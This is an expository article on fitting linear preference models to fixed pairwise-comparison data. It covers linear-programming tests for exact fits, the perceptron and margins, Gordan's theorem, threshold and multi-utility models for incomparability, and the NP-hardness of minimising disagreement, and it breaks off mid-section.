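# Fitting a preference model to a fixed set of pairwise comparisons, and why minimising disagreement is hard

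## What is being fitted, and to what?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their judgements. The data are often pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two options and reports which is better. A computer program then looks for a preference model, a general rule that gives the same verdicts and also ranks pairs that nobody has judged. Suppose the set of comparisons is fixed and the rule must be a weighted sum of measurable features. A computer can quickly find out whether some choice of weights reproduces every judgement. If none does, the program can look instead for the weights that contradict the fewest judgements, but no known method does this quickly on every data set.

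The problem arises wherever someone wants a machine to act on human values without first writing those values down as numbers. A donor may not know whether fairness deserves 30 or 40 per cent of the weight in a funding decision, but still find it easy to choose between two programmes. It is plausible, but still an assumption, that people find comparisons easier to give than weights. Collecting comparisons is common practice, and *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) mentions its use in recommendation systems, kidney exchange algorithms and, most prominently, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of options, then use its scores to fine-tune a language model.

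### Alternatives, judgements and models

Take five aid programmes, each with a score for people helped followed by a score for fairness:

A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (2, 4), D = (4, 0), E = (0, 3).

Each programme is an alternative, one of the options being compared. Its two numbers form a feature vector, the list of numbers that describes an alternative. The learner has no other information about the programme. If two programmes had the same two numbers, no rule based on those numbers could tell them apart, whatever the donor knew about the people running them.

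A donor can judge a pair in several ways. A comparison ranks one alternative strictly above the other. Indifference means that the donor considers the two equally good. Incomparability means that the donor considers them neither better, worse nor equal, perhaps because the number of people helped and fairness seem to have no common measure. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) uses "incomparable" more broadly, for any two objects where a person prefers neither to the other, which includes indifference. The distinction matters for fitting because a rule that gives every alternative a number can produce a tie but cannot express incomparability, since any two numbers are either equal or in order.

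The donor in the example makes four judgements, all comparisons: A over B, C over A, D over C and E over B.

A model class is the set of preference models from which the learner may choose. The class that matters most in what follows is that of linear models. A linear model has one weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature of an alternative by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and ranks the alternative with the higher total first. With weights w = (w₁, w₂) and features x = (x₁, x₂), the score is

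w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and with more features the sum has more terms. The weights may be any numbers, negative ones included. Ge and colleagues work with a narrower class, in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, so that more of a feature never counts against an alternative.

A linear model ranks A above B exactly when w · A > w · B, or equivalently when w · (A − B) > 0, so only the difference between the two feature vectors matters. The difference vector of a comparison is the preferred alternative's feature vector minus the other's. For A over B, it is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The model reproduces the comparison if the weighted sum of the difference vector is positive, and reproduces an indifference only if the sum is exactly zero.

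A disagreement is a judgement in the data that the chosen model does not reproduce, and an exact fit is a model with no disagreements. As a trial, give people helped and fairness the same weight, w = (1, 1):

| Judgement | Difference vector | Weighted sum | Does the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (2, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| C over A | (−1, 3) | 2 | Yes |
| D over C | (2, −4) | −2 | No |
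| E over B | (−1, 1) | 0 | No: a tie |

Equal weights leave two disagreements. One is the tie between E and B, which counts because the donor ranked E strictly higher. If ties did not count, the problem would be trivial, because setting every weight to zero ties every pair and so produces no disagreements. Ge and colleagues break ties by tossing a fair coin, which suits them because they study the probability of error, but it would be awkward for a plain count.

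Whether an exact fit exists depends on the model class as well as the data. The donor's four judgements put D above C, C above A, A above B, and E above B. They contain no cycle, so a class that allows an arbitrary score for every programme contains an exact fit, such as D = 5, C = 4, A = 3, E = 2, B = 1. But a list of arbitrary scores gives no guidance about a sixth programme. Some classes lie between linear models and arbitrary scores. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) describes models that put weights on combinations of features as well as on single ones. With n yes-or-no features, the fullest version can represent any ranking, including ties, but needs 2ⁿ − 1 weights. For ten features, that is 1,023 weights, compared with ten in a linear model.

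No model that gives a single verdict for each pair can agree with every possible set of comparisons. If the donor ranks A above B on Monday and B above A on Tuesday, and the features have not changed, the model must disagree with at least one of the two judgements.

### Fitting everything, or as much as possible

One task is to decide whether the class contains an exact fit. The other, the minimum-disagreement problem, is to find a model in the class with the fewest disagreements. When an exact fit exists, the minimum is zero, so only exact fits solve the second problem.

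An exact fit to strict comparisons is never unique. Gilbert and colleagues observe that, for their models, the set of parameter values compatible with the data is either empty or infinite. This also holds for linear models, because if some weights make every weighted sum positive, doubling the weights keeps the sums positive, and so does any small enough change to the weights. The first task is therefore only to determine whether that set is empty, and choosing among its members is a separate matter.

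Both tasks belong to passive learning, in which the learner works from data already collected and cannot choose which pairs people compared. In active learning, the learner chooses the next pair to ask about, usually based on earlier answers. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) therefore measures performance both by the number of judgements that the final ranking contradicts and by the number of judgements the algorithm requested. A passive learner can reduce only the number of contradictions. Real projects often mix the two approaches. Ge and colleagues point out that people who train reward models frequently select the pairs with care. Even then, someone still has to choose a model after the answers are collected, when the data are as fixed as in the passive case.

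### Polynomial time, NP and NP-completeness

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time grows with the size of the input. For preference data, that size depends on the number of judgements, the number of features and the number of digits in the feature values. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A crude way to minimise disagreement is to try discarding every possible set of judgements and check whether some model fits the rest. This method does not run in polynomial time, because each additional judgement doubles the number of sets. The number of sets grows from 16 with four judgements to more than a trillion with forty.

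The theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so we restate the task as one: given the judgements and a whole number k, does the class contain a model with at most k disagreements? *Learning to Order Things* (2011) states a similar problem about orderings, but with a minimum level of agreement instead of a maximum number of disagreements.

Rephrasing the problem as a yes-or-no question loses little. Someone who could answer the question quickly could ask it for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the first yes, which gives the minimum. They could then go through the judgements one at a time, permanently deleting each one whose removal lowers the minimum. The remaining judgements have an exact fit, and for linear models a computer can find its weights quickly. Conversely, anyone who knows the minimum can answer the question for every k, so if the question is hard, finding the best model is hard too.

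P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have certificates, short pieces of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The definition doesn't require certificates for no answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone with the data could check its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months to show that no shorter route existed, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

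For the aid programmes, the weights (1, 1) certify that the answer is yes when k = 2, and checking this takes four short sums. They don't settle the case k = 1. A certificate can also be a list of at most k judgements to give up. To check the list, we test whether some weights fit all the other judgements. This is a linear programme, a problem of satisfying linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. With this certificate, it doesn't matter how many digits the weights might need, and the question is in NP for linear models.

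Proving that a question is among the hardest in NP requires a reduction. A reduction from question X to question Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then also answer X quickly, so Y is at least as hard as X. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because reductions can be chained, we can prove a new question NP-hard by reducing a single known NP-complete question to it. Reducing a question about preference data to a known hard problem would not prove that the question is hard, because easy questions can be reduced to hard problems too.

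Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives familiar examples of NP-complete problems, including finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other and colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Tens of thousands of such problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

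Whether P equals NP is still an open problem, so a proof of NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if the two classes differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) offers one reason to think they do, which is that a polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. The post states clearly that this is not a proof.

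A problem can be NP-complete without requiring exponential time. The exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that 3-SAT does require it. 3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of three-part conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the hypothesis is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the argument himself but considered it safe to accept. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass a month later. The running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains unresolved.

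All of this concerns the worst case. As *Computational Complexity* points out, P and NP could differ while practical programs still work well on the instances people care about. Small instances are easy anyway. With four judgements about aid programmes, there are only 16 possible sets of judgements to give up, and the natural one to try first is the empty set, which means checking whether any weights fit all four.

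## How can one tell whether a linear model fits every comparison?

Each comparison gives one linear inequality in the weights, so the data set forms a linear programme, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The computer returns weights that fit every comparison if any exist. Otherwise, it can return a small set of comparisons that no weights reproduce together, which anyone can check by adding up a few vectors.

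### From comparisons to inequalities

In the condition for ranking x above y, w · (x − y) > 0, only the weights are unknown, so it is a linear inequality. The donor's judgements about the aid programmes give four of them:

| Judgement | Inequality | Weighted sum for w = (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2w₁ − w₂ > 0 | 8 |
| C over A | −w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 | 1 |
| D over C | 2w₁ − 4w₂ > 0 | 2 |
| E over B | −w₁ + w₂ > 0 | −3 |

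The weights (5, 2) reproduce every judgement except E over B, and no weights reproduce all four. Doubling the inequality for C over A and adding the one for D over C gives 2w₂ > 0, so fairness must have a positive weight. Those two judgements then require a point of people helped to be worth more than two but less than three points of fairness, but E over B requires it to be worth less than one.

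With two features, this is easy to work out by hand. With hundreds of features, it takes an algorithm, and linear programming algorithms need inequalities that allow equality. Writing w · (x − y) ≥ 0 won't do, because it would let in the all-zero weights. The usual remedy is to require

w · (x − y) ≥ 1.

Requiring every weighted sum to be at least 1 excludes no ranking that an exact fit could produce. The number of comparisons is finite, so an exact fit has a smallest sum, and that sum is positive. Dividing all the weights by it makes the smallest sum equal to 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, the weights (2.5, 1) give the first three judgements sums of 4, 0.5 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 turns the weights into (5, 2) and the sums into 8, 1 and 2. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) use 1 in their constraints and point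 out that any positive constant would work.

The linear programme for the whole data set is therefore to find w such that w · d ≥ 1 for every difference vector d. It has one unknown per feature and one inequality per comparison.

### Why this takes polynomial time

The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm proven to solve linear programs in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain some of the fitting weights if any exist. It tests the weights at the centre. If they violate a comparison, all fitting weights must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The method discards the other half, encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and tests the new centre. Each step shrinks the volume by at least a factor that depends only on the number of features. Because the feature values have a limited number of digits, the set of fitting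 weights is either empty or larger than some minimum volume. After polynomially many steps, the method has either found a fit or shrunk the ellipsoid below that minimum, which means no weights fit every comparison.

The number of steps in this argument grows with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of comparisons and features. This is compatible with polynomial time because the digits are part of the input. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (2022) explains why this dependence on digits is hard to avoid. A general method of finding exact fits without it would also be a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the digits. Nobody had such an algorithm when the paper appeared.

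### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, is much simpler than the ellipsoid method and predates it. It is one of the oldest algorithms for linear classification. Such algorithms also work on preference data because, as Ge and colleagues observe, predicting comparisons with a linear model is the same problem as learning a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane. Here the points are difference vectors and the plane passes through the origin.

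The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and goes through the comparisons one by one. It adds d to the weights if w · d is zero or negative, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It repeats the list until it completes a full pass without a change.

In the first pass, the donor's first three judgements change the weights to (2, −1), then (1, 2), then (3, −2). The method overshoots in one direction and then the other for several more passes. It reaches (5, 2) in the ninth pass, after 16 updates in total, and the tenth pass changes nothing.

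Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron always stops if an exact fit exists, and gave a limit on the number of updates. The limit depends on the margin. For weights of length 1, the margin is the smallest weighted sum over all the comparisons, and the margin of the data set, ρ, is the largest margin that any such weights achieve. Let r be the length of the longest difference vector. Novikoff's mistake bound, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, state it, is that the perceptron makes at most

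r² / ρ²

updates. Their proof compares two estimates of the length of w after M updates.

Let v be weights of length 1 that achieve the margin ρ. After M updates, w is a sum of M difference vectors, each of which adds at least ρ to v · w. Hence v · w ≥ Mρ, and since v has length 1, the length of w is at least Mρ. Each update also changes the squared length of w by 2(w · d) + |d|². The perceptron only updates when w · d is zero or negative, so the squared length grows by at most r² each time and is at most Mr² after M updates. Therefore M²ρ² ≤ Mr², and so M ≤ r²/ρ².

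For the donor's first three judgements, r² is 20 and ρ² is 2/29, so the bound is 290 updates. The perceptron needed 16.

The bound grows quickly as the margin shrinks, and on some data the actual number of updates does too. Suppose a data set has just two difference vectors, (1, −1000) and (−1, 1001). The weights (2001, 2) fit both. The perceptron only adds whole-number vectors, so its weights here are always whole numbers, and no whole-number fit is smaller than (2001, 2) in either weight. To reach a fit, the perceptron must make more than four million updates. Replacing 1000 and 1001 with 10,000 and 10,001 adds one digit to the largest numbers and multiplies the number of updates by about a hundred.

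So the perceptron doesn't run in polynomial time, though Hoberg and Rothvoss (2016), in *An Improved Deterministic Rescaling for Linear Programming Algorithms*, note that its simplicity and robustness make it useful in practice. By their account, John Dunagan and Santosh Vempala made the running time polynomial in 2004 by adding a step that occasionally stretches the space, in a partly random way, to widen the margin. Javier Peña and Negar Soheili later removed the randomness, and Hoberg and Rothvoss found a faster version. Each of Dunagan and Vempala's rescalings multiplies the margin by roughly 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of features. With ten features, about 145 rescalings would raise a margin of one in a million to about 1. *Solving Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that the running time of Dunagan and Vempala's algorithm grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, while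 the original perceptron's grows with the square of 1/ρ.

Another weakness of the original perceptron is that it never stops when no exact fit exists, because every pass contains at least one mistake. Someone watching it run can't tell whether it needs more time or no exact fit exists, unless they know in advance how small the margin could be. Mohri and Rostamizadeh remark that data from real problems typically have no exact fit.

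### The maximum-margin method

The perceptron stops at whichever exact fit it reaches first. The maximum-margin method chooses the weights that achieve the margin of the data set. To compute them, scale each candidate so that its smallest weighted sum is 1. Its margin is then 1 divided by its length, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest weights. The task becomes

minimise |w|² subject to w · d ≥ 1 for every difference vector d.

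This problem has the same inequalities as the linear programme, plus a quadratic quantity to minimise. Computers can also solve problems of this form in polynomial time. This problem is the basic version of the support vector machine, which Gilbert and colleagues list alongside the perceptron among the methods used to learn preferences from fixed data.

For the donor's first three judgements, the widest-margin weights are w = (3.5, 1.5). The weighted sums are 5.5 for A over B and exactly 1 for both C over A and D over C. The margin is about 0.26, compared with 0.19 for (5, 2). Both sets of weights rank all five programmes in the same order, although they value people helped at slightly different rates relative to fairness. Whether a wider margin gives better predictions is a separate question from whether a fit exists. Counting people in hundreds instead of thousands can change which ranking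 has the widest margin, but it can't change whether an exact fit exists.

*Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (Ramdas and Peña, 2014) describes the margin in another way. The weighted averages of the difference vectors, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, form the vectors' convex hull. With two features, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the vectors. If an exact fit exists, the margin is the distance from the origin to the hull. If the hull contains the origin, the distance is zero and no exact fit exists. In the example, the hull's nearest point to the origin is (7/29, 3/29), which lies in the same direction as the maximum-margin weights.

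### How to prove that no weights fit

That last fact is Gordan's theorem, and it provides the certificate of failure. Call the difference vectors d₁, …, dₘ. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are weights w with w · dᵢ > 0 for every i.
- There are coefficients λ₁, …, λₘ, none negative and not all zero, with λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ = 0.

The two statements can't both be true. If they were, the dot product of w with the sum in the second statement would be zero, since that sum is the zero vector. But the dot product also equals λ₁(w · d₁) + … + λₘ(w · dₘ), which is positive because every weighted sum w · dᵢ is positive and so is at least one coefficient.

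Conversely, if there are no such coefficients, then suitable weights exist. In that case the convex hull doesn't contain the origin, so its closest point to the origin, p, is nonzero. We can use p as the weights. If some difference vector d had p · d ≤ 0, moving a little way from p towards d would bring us closer to the origin without leaving the hull, which contradicts the choice of p. So p · d is positive for every d, and p fits every comparison. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) gives a similar proof, in which a plane separates two regions.

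For the donor's judgements, the certificate takes one line. Adding the difference vectors for C over A, D over C and E over B gives

(−1, 3) + (2, −4) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0).

The coefficients are 1 for these three judgements and 0 for A over B. Adding the linear programme's three inequalities w · d ≥ 1 for these judgements gives 0 ≥ 3. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative combination of them produces an obvious contradiction like this one. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out several versions of the lemma, and applying the one for unrestricted unknowns to w · d ≥ 1 gives Gordan's condition directly. Gordan's theorem is older than the lemma. *Exploring Continuous Tensegrities* (2007) dates it to 1873, and *One-sided approximation in affine function spaces* (2015) notes that mathematicians now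 typically derive it from Farkas' lemma.

The donor's four judgements contain no cycle, so they aren't obviously contradictory. The donor prefers D to C and C to A, which by transitivity implies preferring D to A. Moving from A to D gains one point on people helped and loses one on fairness. Moving from B to E does the reverse, and the donor also prefers E to B. A linear model gives a trade the same value wherever it starts, so it can't score both moves as improvements. A donor could hold both preferences coherently, for example because they like programmes that concentrate on one goal.

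A certificate also doesn't identify a mistaken judgement. C over A appears in the sum above, but discarding it doesn't make a fit possible, because the remaining judgements have a certificate of their own:

2 × (2, −1) + (2, −4) + 6 × (−1, 1) = (0, 0).

This one uses A over B twice, D over C once and E over B six times. Discarding D over C makes a fit possible, with weights (2, 3), and so does discarding E over B, with weights (5, 2). The minimum number of disagreements for the donor's data is therefore one, and nothing in the data favours either repair.

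A certificate that no linear model fits never needs more comparisons than the number of features plus one, however large the data set. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, which von Stengel uses to limit the size of solutions. With ten features, for example, eleven comparisons are enough, even if the data contain a million. A computer can find the coefficients with a second linear programme, in which the λs are the unknowns and must be non-negative, add up to 1 and make the combination zero. Exactly one of the two programmes has a solution, so both a yes and a no answer have short certificates.

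Ramdas and Peña also prove a graded version of the theorem. For any γ ≥ 0, either some weights achieve a margin greater than γ, or some weighted average of the difference vectors lies within γ of the origin. If the largest achievable margin is small, the data therefore come close to containing a certificate that no linear model fits. When the vectors all have length 1, this margin also measures how far they must move to reach the border between data that a linear model fits and data that it does not.

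### Ranking without features

Sometimes the only information about the alternatives is which ones people preferred. This is a special case of the linear model in which each alternative has its own weight. With five programmes, A has the feature vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B has (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Each programme's score is then its weight. The difference vector for A over B has 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and zeros elsewhere.

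In this case, Gordan's condition holds exactly when the comparisons contain a cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each option appears once as the better one and once as the worse, so the three difference vectors sum to zero. Conversely, if a non-negative combination sums to zero, any comparison with a positive coefficient contributes a negative number for its worse option. To cancel that number, the combination must include another comparison in which the same option is the better one. The same argument applies to that comparison's worse option, and so on. Since there are finitely many options, this path eventually returns to one it has already visited, which completes a cycle.

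Topological sorting can settle the question here without a linear programme. It looks for an alternative that no remaining comparison ranks below another, puts it next in the order, deletes the comparisons that involve it and repeats. If it places every alternative, the order is an exact fit, and any scores that decrease along the order will represent it. If it gets stuck, every remaining alternative has another remaining one ranked above it, so stepping upwards from one to the next must eventually go round a cycle. With suitable bookkeeping, the sort takes time proportional to the number of alternatives plus the number of comparisons. For the donor's judgements, one possible result is D, C, A, E, B.

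When alternatives have features, a cycle still rules out a linear fit, because the difference vectors around the cycle sum to zero. But the donor's judgements show that comparisons without a cycle can also lack a linear fit. Checking for cycles misses conflicts that appear only when a single rate of exchange between the features has to fit every comparison.

### Non-negative weights and interactions

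The problem remains a linear programme under many refinements of the linear model. To get the non-negative weights of Ge and colleagues, for example, we add the inequality wⱼ ≥ 0 for each feature, solve the programme and divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The weights (5, 2) become (5/7, 2/7).

Requiring non-negative weights slightly changes the certificate of failure. By Ville's theorem, which von Stengel derives from Gordan's, no non-negative weights fit exactly when some non-negative combination of the difference vectors, with not all coefficients zero, has no positive entry. Suppose a donor gives up three points of fairness to gain two points of people helped, and in another comparison gives up two points of people helped to gain one of fairness. With people helped as the first entry, the difference vectors (2, −3) and (−2, 1) sum to (0, −2). Together the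 two trades lose fairness and gain nothing, so no non-negative weights give both trades a positive score. The weights (−1, −1) fit both choices, but they count both goals as harmful.

A model can also include interactions between features, as long as they are chosen beforehand. An interaction is one more number describing each alternative. If we give the aid programmes a third feature, people helped multiplied by fairness, the weights (3, 3, −1) exactly fit the four judgements that no linear model could fit before. The scores are 12 for D, 10 for C, 9 for A, 9 for E and 7 for B. The negative weight on the product favours programmes that concentrate on a single goal, which is why the model can score D above A and also E above B.

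*Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to generalised additive utilities, which split the score into a sum of tables, each covering a small group of features. In one example, a meal has beef or fish, red or white wine, and lemon or mustard. Someone prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. If the main course, wine and condiment each contribute a separate amount, beef would have to be worth both more and less than fish. Adding a table for main course and wine to a table for main course and condiment represents the person's entire ranking of the eight meals.

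Every table entry is an unknown, and a meal's score is the sum of the entries that apply to it, so each comparison is still a linear inequality. Bigot and colleagues show that the programme has polynomial size if each table covers at most a fixed number of features. With twenty yes-or-no features and tables for all single features and all pairs, there are 800 unknowns for more than a million alternatives.

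Gilbert and colleagues allow any chosen collection of interactions, including large ones. One of their examples has four yes-or-no features, and a model with one weight for each feature and one for a single three-feature interaction fits the whole ranking. That model has five weights, while one with every interaction of up to three features would need fourteen. Once the collection is fixed, a linear programme can determine whether it fits. Choosing the collection is a separate problem, and for some other model classes even deciding whether an exact fit exists is hard.

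## What changes when people may say that neither option is better?

So far, every judgement in the donor's data has ranked one programme above another. If the donor may also answer "neither", that answer could mean that the two programmes are equally good, that they are too close to call, or that there are strong reasons to prefer each one. Each meaning calls for a different model, and for each model we can still check in polynomial time whether an exact fit exists. The task becomes NP-complete if the model must explain every "neither" as a disagreement among just three sets of weights and the number of features is unlimited.

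### Incomparable or equally good?

Someone comparing two alternatives can find the first better, the second better, the two equally good or the two incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use these four answers, following the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, and call a pair incomparable only when none of the other answers applies. Classical utility theory excludes incomparability because its completeness axiom requires a person to rank any two alternatives or find them equally good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory that does not assume this axiom. According to Drago and colleagues, he argued that forcing people to decide when they cannot violates their rationality.

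Philosophers use the small-improvement test to separate incomparability from indifference. Suppose the donor considers neither of two new programmes, F = (0, 5) and G = (2, 0), better than the other. The donor prefers a slightly improved version of G, G⁺ = (2.1, 0), to G because it helps more people and is no less fair. If F and G were equally good, anything better than G would also be better than F. So if the donor still says "neither" about F and G⁺, the donor can't have meant by the first answer that F and G were equally good.

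The test doesn't reveal what the answer did mean, because a donor who is sure that one option is better but can't work out which would respond in the same way. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, list several sources of indecision, including missing information, differences too small to notice and a basic inability to compare alternatives with several attributes. A committee whose members disagree can be indecisive too. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe another test, proposed by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which treats a pair as incomparable if the person will pay a small price to postpone the choice. Paying makes sense for someone waiting for more information, but not for someone who is indifferent.

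Drago and colleagues distinguish defects in the data, the question or the person's reasoning from a real conflict among the person's aims as causes of a "neither" answer. They report that practical methods usually discard the pair without separating these cases. That loses information if the donor's "neither" reflects a conflict, because the answer shows roughly where the donor's aims balance.

### Equal scores and thresholds

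The simplest model treats "neither" as a tie. For a pair x and y, this adds the equation

w · (x − y) = 0,

which a linear programme can handle as easily as an inequality. The difference vector for F over G is (−2, 5), so a tie requires 5w₂ = 2w₁. The weights (5, 2) satisfy this equation and also reproduce the donor's first three judgements, A over B, C over A and D over C.

Each independent tie removes one degree of freedom from the model's weights. With two features, the tie between F and G fixes the ratio w₂/w₁ at 0.4. A tie between F and G⁺ would need a ratio of 0.42, so no linear model with nonzero weights can produce both. In general, with n features, n − 1 independent ties fix the weights up to scale, and one more independent tie leaves only the all-zero weights.

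A threshold makes room for more answers. The model ranks one alternative above another only if the difference in score exceeds some amount t, and otherwise answers "neither". Each "neither" adds two linear inequalities,

−t ≤ w · (x − y) ≤ t,

and each strict comparison now requires w · d > t. If the threshold is unknown, it can be one more variable in the linear programme, with t ≥ 0. The same rescaling as before turns the strict condition into w · d ≥ t + 1. The idea has a long history in statistics. Drago and colleagues mention a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, who interpreted the threshold as a limit on the judge's sensory perception.

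A threshold model can reproduce the donor's answers in the small-improvement test. With weights (100, 41) and t = 7, F scores 5 more than G and 5 less than G⁺, so both differences fall within the threshold. G⁺ scores 10 more than G, enough for a strict preference. The first three judgements have weighted sums of 159, 23 and 36, all above the threshold.

Suppose a second improvement gives G⁺⁺ = (2.2, 0), and the donor prefers G⁺⁺ to G⁺ but still says "neither" about F and G⁺⁺. Then no choice of weights and threshold t reproduces all the donor's answers. Each improvement must add more than t to the score, so G⁺⁺ must score over 2t more than G. But G and G⁺⁺ must each score within t of F, so they can't be more than 2t apart.

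The failure occurs because a threshold model depends only on the net difference in score, which can be the same for a near tie and a clash of large considerations. With weights (5, 2), F and G both score 10. Two programmes a hundred times as large, (0, 500) and (200, 0), both score 1,000. The difference is zero in both pairs, as it is for two identical programmes, so the same small improvement would break the deadlock in all three cases. That is reasonable if "neither" means that the donor can't perceive a difference. But if the donor is torn between helping many people and treating them fairly, we would expect the larger conflict to take a larger improvement to settle.

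### Several sets of weights

Another model uses a set W of weight vectors and ranks x above y only if every vector in W gives x the higher score. If one vector gives x the higher score and another gives y the higher score, the alternatives are incomparable. They are equally good if every vector gives them equal scores. The vectors could represent members of a committee, or one person's different views of how much fairness matters.

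This model has a foundation in utility theory. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries that doesn't require the completeness axiom. It assumes that a person's preferences are transitive and continuous, and don't change when the same third lottery is mixed into both options in the same proportion. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) states the result that there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Expected utility is a weighted sum, with the probabilities as features and the utilities of the outcomes as weights. With finitely many outcomes, the theorem therefore describes a set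 of linear models that must all agree for one lottery to be at least as good as another.

The theorem also makes the set essentially unique, though different sets can still give the same verdicts. For example, adding the average of two members of W never changes an answer. If all the original vectors favour x, so does the average, and adding a vector can't remove a disagreement between two others. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, accordingly represents incomplete preferences by a convex set, which contains all such averages. Some problems in the general theory don't arise for finite sets, and a finite data set never needs more than finitely many vectors. In a correction with the same title as his original paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of his theorems as stated but showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

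### Testing a set of weights against the data

Suppose the data contain strict comparisons with difference vectors d₁, …, dₘ and some pairs that the donor calls incomparable. For each incomparable pair, let e be the difference between the two feature vectors, in either order. Some set W fits all the judgements exactly when two conditions hold:

- Some weight vector w satisfies w · dᵢ > 0 for every strict comparison.
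- For each incomparable pair, two weight vectors that both satisfy every strict comparison rank the pair in opposite ways. One has w · e > 0 and the other has w · e < 0.

Any W that fits must meet these conditions, because all its vectors satisfy every strict comparison and, for each incomparable pair, two of them rank the pair in opposite orders. Conversely, if the conditions hold, we can collect the weight vectors they guarantee into one set. This set fits, because every vector in it satisfies every strict comparison and each incomparable pair has its two opposing vectors.

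The test solves one linear programme for the first condition and two for each incomparable pair, so it runs in polynomial time. We can test each incomparable pair separately. The two vectors for one pair may rank another incomparable pair in any way, because adding vectors can't remove a disagreement. If the data also contain indifferences, we add the equation for each one to every programme.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's definition of "better" is slightly weaker. It allows some members of W to score two alternatives equally, as long as none scores the worse one higher and at least one scores the better one higher. This doesn't change the test. Suppose W fits under the weaker definition. For each strict comparison, choose a member that gives it a positive weighted sum, and add the chosen members together. The total gives every strict comparison a positive sum. Adding a small positive multiple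 of this total to each member of W turns any ties on the strict comparisons into positive sums. If the multiple is small enough, the members still disagree on the incomparable pairs.

In the donor's data, the first three judgements require w₁ to be positive and w₂ to be between 1/3 and 1/2 of w₁. F and G tie when w₂ is 0.4 of w₁. This is inside the range, so weights that reproduce the first three judgements can favour either option, and their incomparability fits. For example, the weights (10, 4.5) give F a score of 22.5 and G 20, while (10, 3.5) give F 17.5 and G 20.

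The same two vectors still fit after both of the improvements that the threshold model could not accommodate. G⁺⁺ scores 22 under each vector, which is still below 22.5 and above 17.5. G must gain more than 0.25 points of people helped for both vectors to favour it over F. For the pair a hundred times as large, the programme that helps more people would need to gain more than 25 points.

C over A and D over C rule out incomparability of B and E, just as they ruled out E over B, because their difference vectors add up to (1, −1), the one for B over E, so every fitting vector must favour B. Farkas' lemma gives a certificate like this whenever incomparability is ruled out. If the strict comparisons are jointly satisfiable, the donor can call a pair incomparable exactly when those comparisons don't already settle it, meaning that neither the pair's difference vector nor its reverse is a non-negative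 combination of the vectors from the strict comparisons.

All weights that fit the first three judgements rank the original five programmes in the order D, C, A, B, E, so calling any of their ten pairs "incomparable" would be inconsistent. F and G both fall between A and B, but the judgements don't determine which of the two ranks higher.

The models respond differently to further answers from the donor. Each row adds the judgements listed to the first three:

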